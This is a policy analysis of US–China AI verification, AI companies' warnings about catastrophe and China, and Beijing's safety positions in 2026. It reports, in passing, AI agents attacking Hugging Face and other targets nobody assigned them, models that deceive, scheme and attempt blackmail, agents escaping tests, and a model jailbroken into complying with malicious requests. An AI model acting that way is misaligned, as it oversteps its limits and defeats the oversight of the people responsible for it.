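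They have improved since then, on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which taps and reruns the work of a single rack of Nvidia chips. A rack is far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips, and Amodo has an interest in the field's growth because it builds these tools. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. As of 24 November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still described the methods as varying in maturity and in need of testing.

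The next table adds methods for finding chips, some of them from Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Large undeclared sites | In use | Small or concealed sites |
| On-site inspection | Chips are where the owner says they are | In use for exports | Faked equipment, and access to secrets |
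| Timing of a chip's replies | Roughly where a working chip is | Possible within about a year | Chips in transit or storage |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Possible with little preparation | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Taps, power meters and reruns | Whether the declared work is real | Small pilots | Ways to fake the evidence |
| Security features in chips | Detailed records of a chip's work | Basic versions exist | The other side may not trust the chip's maker |

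### Inspection and secrecy

Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often take the place of missing verification technology. If no device can prove what a data center is computing, an inspector can go in and look. MIRI's draft starts with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips.

Such access could also let a foreign government steal model weights, copy training methods or learn what an army uses AI for. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because a state must show enough to prove that it is complying, and what it shows may help its rival in a later war. The same problem kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban.

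Better technology may not remove the trade-off. AI that can spot a hidden training run in a data center's records can also infer other things from them, so Daley expects improvements to create new problems. A government might respond to better analysis by releasing less data, and opponents at home could use the resulting doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Baker and colleagues hope that devices approved by both sides could check one narrow point, such as whether a run exceeded the limit, without releasing anything else. Amodo proposes the same approach, but such devices still need research, and for now the most dependable ways of checking what chips do also reveal the most.

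Hawks would like inspectors in Chinese data centers, but the same treaty would admit Chinese inspectors to American ones. American companies are ahead, so they have more secrets worth stealing. The United States accepted a similar exchange with the Soviet Union under the INF Treaty, but American missile factories contained less technology that the Soviets couldn't build themselves.

Daley suggests a smaller bargain that might need less access. Each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let a joint body check the declarations against records of chip use. The countries would avoid some surprises without having to stop any training, but one that expected a small lead to become permanent would still have no reason to join. The bargain would reduce the risk of losing control of AI less than MIRI's draft would, because a declared run could still produce a dangerous system.

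### Chip tracking for export controls

Washington has a reason to track chips even if it never signs an agreement. Export controls depend on knowing whether chips sold to a buyer in Southeast Asia, for example, stay there. Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the Commerce Department's export control bureau could use within about a year. One method is to measure how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. Another is to ask an owner at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip.

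An alleged smuggling scheme shows how inspectors could be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check credentials in advance and test whether the machines run.

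They also say that export enforcement would be a chance to test the same methods, which could later be used to monitor an international agreement. Hawks who want to hold China back and treaty supporters who want an enforceable pause can therefore both vote to fund chip tracking. Baker and colleagues also see a benefit for companies, since reliable checks on how buyers use chips might let Washington replace some broad bans with narrower rules.

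A chip-location feature built for export enforcement would cover only part of what a treaty needs. It would track American chips abroad, but a treaty would also have to cover the much larger number inside the United States and the chips China designs for itself. Building the feature for export enforcement could make it cheaper to adapt for a treaty, but Chinese officials would hardly trust a tool that Washington had ordered to enforce controls against them.

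### Talking without signing

R Street supports dialogue with China but opposes any binding limit. Its main precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. The treaty seemed to work for about a decade, but in 1934 Japan announced that it was leaving and began to build without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty. R Street's other example is the Soviet Union, which stayed in a treaty banning biological weapons while secretly running a program to make them. R Street expects both open withdrawal and secret cheating with AI, which it says has "no equivalent of naval tonnage".

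The Soviet case is weak evidence against verification because the Biological Weapons Convention had no verification provisions. Japan announced its exit from the naval treaty, so that case is less about detection than about how quickly a country could build what the treaty had banned. Scher and colleagues admit that a country with working chips could break out fast, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because people want to use existing AI.

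The Washington treaty also fits Salib's warning. It allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and many Japanese officers resented this. A limit that froze today's American lead would put China in a similar position. Salib and Goldstein think Washington should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, but a country that joins a treaty under threat may still want to leave it.

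R Street's point about tonnage is partly right. Inspectors can count computing operations, and the limits in MIRI's draft are based on them. But each operation becomes three times as useful for building AI every year, and a ton of battleship never improved that fast. Any limit on computing therefore needs regular revision, and each revision is a new opportunity for either country to quarrel or leave.

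In May 2026, after Trump had visited Beijing, senators disagreed about talks with China, but not along party lines. Blumenthal, the Democrat who co-wrote S. 2938, told Semafor that he wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. His position is consistent, since a person can want strict testing of American models without wanting to discuss it with Beijing. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted talks about the limits of AI "just so there is some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details.

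In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", a position between those of R Street and MIRI. Each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and scientists would exchange methods, such as tests of whether a model can evade human control. Sheehan says Americans should be glad if, for example, a rival adopts a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He also rules out trading safety promises for looser chip controls because, he argues, a government that treats safety as a concession won't work on it seriously.

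Sheehan's plan needs little verification because neither side promises anything. Talks would still give each side some idea of what the other understands, since officials who have thought hard about a risk sound different from those who haven't. They wouldn't show what the other side will do. The plan also suits measures that a country would want even if its rival did nothing, such as better tests. It doesn't address the pace of AI development, because a government that would slow down only if its rival did needs evidence that the rival has slowed. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. Of the three positions, R Street's is closest to what the two governments did in September 2026, when they announced a channel for AI incidents.

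### Have any hawks changed their minds?

No prominent hawk appears to have publicly accepted limits on AI because of verification. Among senators, Lankford's openness comes closest, but the reason he gave Semafor was that AI would threaten Chinese culture as well as American, and he didn't mention inspections. The pressure for an agreement has come mostly from Democrats. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump in September to seek common testing rules with China and consider a mutual pause.

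Among policy analysts, the plan by Fist and colleagues is the best example of people who take the rivalry seriously and still support verification. They want the government to speed up verification technology so that "mutually distrustful parties" can make agreements, and they also want a longer American lead. They treat verification as an option to have ready, not as a reason to stop competing. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which leading figures at the main AI companies signed in July 2026, asked the government to support such tools for a similar purpose.

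The lack of converts is weak evidence against the argument, because nobody has yet offered hawks a working system. A better test would be to ask hawks beforehand what inspections they would accept. If they couldn't say, they would resemble the people in Washington who told Qian that they wanted a bigger lead but not how big, and this would suggest that they object because they want to stay ahead rather than because they worry about cheating.

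### The three tests

Both threats shape the measures in MIRI's draft. It would not limit training without the fear of superintelligence, and it would have much less need for inspectors if Washington and Beijing trusted each other. Chip tracking on its own does not depend on both threats, since export enforcement would justify it even if nobody had worried about loss of control.

When the two threats call for different measures, Scher and colleagues openly give up the American lead. They also accept that inspections may leak secrets. Few hawks would make either choice today. Fist and colleagues put off the choice for as long as they can by building verification tools while extending the lead. These two aims will conflict if China ever offers to accept inspections in return for a limit that ends the lead.

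Verification could help an agreement survive some shocks. After a surprise like DeepSeek's, officials could check the rival's records instead of guessing, and a new president would have evidence as well as a promise. A sudden improvement in training methods would be more dangerous, because it could make the agreed limit useless even while both countries obeyed it. The warnings of September 2026 were a milder test of the argument, before any agreement existed. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reports that Bernie Sanders responded by calling for a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who had just called for a slowdown, said the hardest problem was what to do if China didn't honor one.

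## Why do AI companies warn of catastrophe and urge beating China?

When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow down in September 2026, he also asked Washington to tighten chip controls on China. Other companies have issued both kinds of warning, though usually not together. Critics suspect that people who sell AI have their own reasons to describe it as dangerous and China as close behind. Statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, provide a partial test of that suspicion.

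### Anthropic, from the "entente" to pacing

Researchers alarmed by how fast OpenAI was moving left it to found Anthropic, so concern about AI itself came first. Amodei set out his position on China in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed an "entente strategy" that he credited to a RAND draft. As Transformer describes it, a group of allied democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep the best chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI. The plan dealt with who would hold power once AI arrived and did not specifically address AI that nobody controls.

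DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made Amodei more insistent on export controls. In an essay quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he called them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He told the newsletter that he had been following DeepSeek for over a year, but that the three to five companies able to build models at or near the frontier, all American, now had a Chinese competitor.

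Anthropic made the same case to Congress in December 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who had advised the Biden White House on technology, testified to a Senate committee for the company. He said that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He also said the Biden administration hadn't acted decisively or quickly enough, and pointed out that Anthropic had refused since September 2025 to serve companies anywhere in the world with majority owners in China or other restricted regions. No other frontier developer had gone that far.

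A month later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put loss of control at the top of his list of worries. He asks readers to imagine that they are the national security advisor of a major state in about 2027, when a country of 50 million geniuses, all of them AI systems, suddenly appears. The advisor's first worry is whether this country is hostile and could dominate the world militarily. Another is that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" might control it. Like MAIM, the thought experiment presents loss of control as a foreign threat.

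In that essay, Amodei rejected the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power, but he thought the danger was real because developers had already seen models deceive, scheme and attempt blackmail. He wanted limited rules at first and stronger ones only if evidence of a concrete danger appeared. He expected more extreme demands to cause a backlash.

The next month Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company imposes on itself, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without it. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A close race with either a Chinese company or OpenAI would be enough, so the rivalry that limits Anthropic's caution here is at least as much commercial as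 national.

In its May 2026 paper *2028*, Anthropic argued that better enforcement of chip controls and an end to the distillation of American models might secure an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months. It said this lead would help safety because, in a close race, companies will skip careful testing and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic added that only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

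These results show that the Chinese model was much easier to misuse. They provide little evidence on whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their systems, the danger Amodei put first in January. The paper describes Anthropic's concern as "the risks to humanity posed by any powerful authoritarian political systems" with the most advanced AI, which keeps humanity as the referent object but makes a government the threat.

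### What changed in September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents with no worse intentions but greater capabilities could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

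He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone seriously, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, including to how it trains its models. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training.

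The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies can't govern dangers on this scale by itself. It wants a United Nations process on verification and an authority with legitimacy beyond any one bloc. Amodei includes other governments, but only "to the extent this is possible", and in the meantime he wants Washington to secure a larger lead.

In the passage on China that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that "US companies are carefully preventing". He thinks that if those projects got through the risks safely, they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. Because the passage allows for both of Amodei's fears, it mostly removes the contradiction that Bauschard sees between them. Its weak point is the claim about American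 companies, because earlier in the same essay Amodei describes an American company's agents attacking targets that nobody had given them.

The size of the American lead explains why a call to slow down comes with a call for tougher chip policy. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra gives the usual estimate of the lead, six to nine months, but thinks it would be closer to 18 without distillation. If the lead limits how long American companies can slow down, as Amodei says, the present one is too short for the year or two he wants. Anthropic needs a much bigger lead or an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is less pessimistic, arguing that Chinese companies would also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

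### OpenAI

According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman was already warning American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete with it. One official came to think the claim was only a sales pitch.

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centers, more government purchases of AI, and looser copyright restrictions on training data. Data centers plausibly affect the balance with China. Copyright might too, but OpenAI was also fighting lawsuits over its training data at the time and would have wanted looser rules regardless of China.

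The Hugging Face attack changed OpenAI's tone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training. Soon afterward he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. A few days later Altman backed Amodei's essay and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI too. After Trump rejected a slowdown, Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

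OpenAI's political money had been going in another direction. In August 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Someone could sincerely want mandatory national rules and still want to defeat candidates who favor badly written ones. But a voter who heard only the committee's message would conclude that regulation helps China.

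### Alexandr Wang

Wang changed his emphasis more than anyone. As head of Scale AI, he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States and that whichever country put AI into warfare fastest would win. The Pentagon gave Scale a $249 million deal in 2022. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." The ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning.

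On 22 November 2026, Wang, who was by then in charge of AI at Meta, published "Superintelligence is arriving" on X. A day earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with help from the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Wang thought AI research was much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so AI would soon be able to automate it.

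TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the essay at length. Wang found it hard to imagine that people could keep control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He criticized the "lazy" belief in his industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that developers only have to make it safe. None of the quoted passages mentions China.

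In March 2025, weeks after the advertisement, Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned about loss of control and advised the United States not to make a bid for dominance. He had apparently held both fears for some time, rather than switching from one to the other, and used whichever suited the occasion.

The November essay also suited Wang's employer, Meta. In a follow-up post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he praised the company for delaying its Muse model for months and for signing the White House's voluntary accord. He also said Mark Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving customers instead of on self-improving AI. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch up. If so, a limit on self-improvement would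 hurt Meta less than it would hurt them, though that doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

More than a thousand employees of AI companies had already addressed the problem together in "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as modest. The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but they weren't asking it to slow anything yet.

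The open letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei and staff from Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, and said in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that progress may one day be so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

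Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Any company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others, so each wants a rule that binds them all. This explains why the signers appealed to the government rather than their employers. Signing also required little sacrifice, because the signers asked no company to act alone.

Anthropic had repeated its position on China shortly before. Willison notes that it was missing from an industry statement supporting openly published models. Instead it published its own position, in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States and called for a crackdown on distillation. Within about a week, people at Anthropic had asked for both a way to slow everyone down and measures to slow China in particular.

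### Do they believe it?

The simplest explanation is that the companies mean what they say, and the evidence is strongest for Anthropic. Amodei has argued since 2024 that democracies need a lead, even where the argument loses him support. While promoting his call for a slowdown, he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) mocks him for it, and a speaker who only wanted to please people frightened of AI would have left out the remark. Anthropic also gave up revenue when it turned away Chinese-owned customers, although the ban may have protected its business by making distillation harder.

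Employees of AI companies can sincerely believe that a careful company should stay in front, but the belief is also convenient because it lets them do work they enjoy, at high salaries, with a clear conscience. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit", and he complains that people accuse it of hype and "doomerism" whenever it speaks about risk. His sincerity doesn't settle whether staying in front is right, which depends on how much time a lead gives and what a government would do with it.

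### Does it pay?

There is long-standing evidence for the commercial explanation, at least for the calls to beat China. A 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a Transformer journalist, on which Transformer's article is largely based, traces how technology companies and investors used the race with China. In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators investigating a privacy scandal that restrictions on facial recognition and similar technology would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race and opposed state AI laws.

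Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done" is an open secret in Washington. Nvidia and Anthropic both present their positions on chip export controls as the way to beat China, but the positions are opposite, and each matches the company's interest. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips, wants the controls tightened.

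The study is good evidence of how people used the argument but weaker evidence of why. It acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe the argument. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also supported RAND and another research center whose staff shaped the Biden administration's thinking on chips. The article is quite critical of chip controls, so if the money influenced it, the effect isn't obvious.

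A commercial motive explains the warnings of catastrophe less well. One theory is that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Alberto mentions people who regard Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a better version of this point. Karpf writes that Anthropic is winning and has told investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion. He argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the public shouldn't let the industry police itself. Fudan University in Shanghai published a similar reading, which compares what companies claim about safety with what they gain.

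Karpf's argument is strong because it applies whether or not Amodei is sincere. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leading company, and Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But warnings of human extinction invite audits, emergency powers and bans, and the bills of 2026 contain all three. Companies that only wanted money would more likely talk about jobs and China, as the super PACs do.

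### Are they telling each audience what it wants to hear?

These messages seem tailored to their audiences. Wang talked about war when addressing the president and about control when addressing the public. OpenAI sent the White House a document in 2025 that referred to China throughout, then asked for national safety rules a year later. Chhabra, speaking to a Senate with a Republican majority, criticized the administration he had served and said that AI companies must put national security first.

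It is hard to prove that Wang tailored his message, because his advertisement and his essay differed in date as well as audience. AI agents had broken into real companies in between, and a reasonable person could have changed his mind. Tailoring also doesn't require lying, since an official of a company that worries about both threats can tell a committee only about the threat in that committee's jurisdiction. Tailoring does damage later, when each audience believes it has heard the company's whole position. Senators who heard only about chips may be surprised when the same company asks to slow down, and may suspect a trick.

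Amodei tailors his message less than the others do, since he gives both warnings to the same readers in his September essay. Even there, his agreement with Bessent looks like a signal to the administration that a slowdown needn't mean weakness.

### What conduct would tell the explanations apart?

A company's statements can't distinguish between these explanations, but decisions that require it to give something up could. The table lists four situations in which a company that wants time for safety should behave differently from one that is protecting its position.

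| Situation | A company that wants time for safety | A company protecting its position |
|---|---|---|
| Its lead over China grows | Slows down by an amount it named in advance | Uses the lead to win customers |
| It falls behind an American rival | Supports the same limits as before | Wants limits aimed at the leader, or none |
| A safety law would slow it more than its rivals | Supports the law | Asks for exemptions |
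| China offers inspections in return for a joint limit | Examines the offer | Finds a new objection |

Anthropic could make the first test possible now by publishing how large a lead it would consider enough. It thinks the United States could achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it hasn't promised to slow down at that point. Another test would come if METR or a similar outside evaluator objected to a profitable model. If Anthropic then delayed the model while a competitor went ahead, the commercial explanation would look much weaker.

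The February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is the most informative decision so far because it weakened a promise that could have been expensive to keep. It counts somewhat against Anthropic but doesn't settle the matter, since a company that cared only about safety might also refuse to stop alone if it believed a less careful competitor would take its place. The change does show that nobody should rely on a company's voluntary promise to pause while it has close competitors, which is roughly what Amodei and the letter's signers now say.

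Comparing a company's public statements with what its lobbyists ask for in the same month could show whether it tailors its message to its audience. OpenAI is a good company to test. If it wants mandatory rules, it should support candidates who would vote for them, including those Leading the Future opposes.

### The companies and the three tests

Anthropic's measures respond to both threats. The evaluators would make little sense without a fear of losing control of AI, and Amodei would have less reason to demand tighter chip controls without a fear of China. OpenAI's requests addressed one threat at a time, first China and then loss of control. Wang's also addressed one at a time, except in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The letter's signers postponed the choice, since they asked only for tools.

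When preventing catastrophe conflicts with staying ahead of China, Anthropic puts staying ahead first. Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applies similar reasoning to any competitor. OpenAI's pause in July is a small exception, because it stopped training without waiting for anyone else. But it did so after its agents had attacked other companies, when continuing would have been hard to defend.

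The companies have emphasized whichever danger the latest shock raised. After DeepSeek released its model, Amodei used the phrase "existentially important" and OpenAI made its submission on China. The letter and the calls for regulation came after the Hugging Face attack. Only Anthropic gave both warnings throughout. The two warnings would be harder to reconcile if a Chinese model overtook the American ones while agents were still escaping from their tests. Amodei's rule would then leave no room to slow down, just when his fears about control would be most urgent.

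## How does Beijing combine AI safety with opposition to containment?

Chinese officials warn that AI could harm humanity unless people keep it under control. They also accuse the United States of containment, meaning a deliberate effort to hold China back, chiefly with chip controls. They propose to address both problems through open cooperation under the United Nations, with extra help for developing countries. This would also end the chip controls, which gives Americans an obvious reason to question how sincere the safety warnings are.

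### The official texts

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, already combined AI safety with opposition to containment. It called governing AI "a common task faced by all countries in the world" and wanted developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It didn't name the United States, which had imposed its first sweeping chip controls a year earlier. The ministry also proposed tests matched to the level of risk, open-source sharing, and an international institution for AI within the UN framework.

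The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* came out in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race". Most of the Chinese plan's thirteen points are about spreading AI, from data centers and clean power to training courses for poorer countries. Only one deals mainly with safety, and it recommends risk assessments, a testing system and emergency preparations. The plan lists controllability among its principles but doesn't mention loss of control. It also calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to treat the UN as "the main channel" for digital governance. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

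The nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is more technical. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, released it after consulting universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in it. An appendix of principles begins with loss of control and calls for a system "to ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority". The suggested safeguards include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers would also leave sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data to keep models from helping terrorists.

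In his opening speech to the conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He also wanted richer countries to help poorer ones so that AI wouldn't create a "new historical injustice".

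The official English version contains only the phrase about human control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi also used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*. As far as she knows, he had never before applied it to AI specifically.

Xi also said that over five years China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries, set up AI application centers with six regional groups, and enable 30 countries to use an AI-powered weather warning system. WAICO now exists and is based in Shanghai. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026), 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement the day before the speech, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

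### How the parts fit together

Chinese officials rarely explain how they connect AI safety with opposition to containment, but their reasoning seems to be that AI can harm people in any country, so every country needs a say in governing it and the means to do so. On this view, a state that restricts chips or models for its own security leaves others dependent and divides the world into blocs with different rules. The restrictions therefore make AI more dangerous, and removing them would improve safety as well as fairness.

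Beijing's argument is weakest where it moves from the danger of AI to the case for wider access. If the main danger is losing control of a superintelligence, spreading advanced chips gives more people the means to build one. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the danger grows with the number of teams. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for promising not to build the bomb. The 2023 Initiative, the 2025 plan and Xi's speech include no comparable call to renounce the most dangerous kinds of AI.

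Chinese officials could fairly answer that a weather warning system brings nobody closer to superintelligence. That is a good defense of most of what Xi offered in Shanghai, but a poor argument against controls on the most advanced chips, which developers need to train the most capable models.

The next table compares the Chinese position with the American position held by Amodei and by Fist and colleagues. It leaves out Trump's position because he mostly relies on the rivalry with China alone.

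| | Chinese official texts | American blended position |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | Humanity, with emphasis on developing countries, and in texts for readers at home the nation and Communist Party rule | Humanity, the United States and other democracies |
| Threat from the technology | AI outside human control, and misuse by criminals and terrorists | AI outside human control, and misuse |
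| Threat from the rival | It shuts others out of chips, models and rule-making, and uses AI to spy and spread propaganda | It overtakes democracies and uses AI to dominate them |
| Remedy | Remove barriers, share open models, make rules through the UN | Restrict chips, build a lead and use it for safety, agree first among democracies |

The two sides agree most about the threat from the technology and least about the remedy, and each thinks the other's remedy makes the world less safe. Amodei thinks chip controls give people time to be cautious, while Beijing sees them as a reason countries can't be cautious together. Each remedy also suits the country it comes from, since China is short of advanced chips and would gain from sharing, while the United States designs most of them and gains from scarcity. Self-interest is therefore no better a reason to dismiss one position than the other.

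The Chinese position is also easier to state consistently. An American who fears both threats has to choose between speed and caution, while Chinese officials can call for both safety and an end to chip controls without visible conflict. The conflict appears only when someone asks whether China would hold back its own models.

Xi's objection to "placing one country's security over that of others" resembles the Palme Commission's doctrine of common security, and the 2023 Initiative also calls for "common" security. But the Commission asked both superpowers to accept limits. The restraint Beijing asks for falls mostly on Washington, apart from general advice that major countries be prudent about military AI.

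### September 2026

Amodei's call on 12 September to slow AI development gave Beijing a chance to say whether it would slow down too. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about it two days later, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance and that all parties should work together, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an NPR report.

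Guo was responding to what Amodei had written about China. His quoted words don't address the pace of AI development, though headlines could easily present them as a Chinese refusal to slow down. The state-run Global Times went further and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Trump, by contrast, rejected a slowdown outright the same day. His claim that China would do nothing to hinder AI is hard to reconcile with Xi's call for new laws and early warning systems in a July speech.

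Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, Beijing would ask, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's essay offers little that would persuade a Chinese official, because it promises China a safer world in which the United States has a bigger lead.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a better picture of how Chinese security officials think in an essay published on 13 September in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. The essay opens by claiming that AI is "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", according to *2026*, a post on a translation blog (Cowhig, 2026). Chen then lists what officials should learn from Xi's statements on AI, with AI's value as a strategic industry first and "the well-being of all humanity" third.

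According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report, Chen was most worried about "hostile forces" using deepfakes and social media bots for "cognitive warfare" against China's political system. He also warned that countries with an advantage in AI might cite national security to impose technology controls and "monopolise" standards. He didn't mention Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls to slow down.

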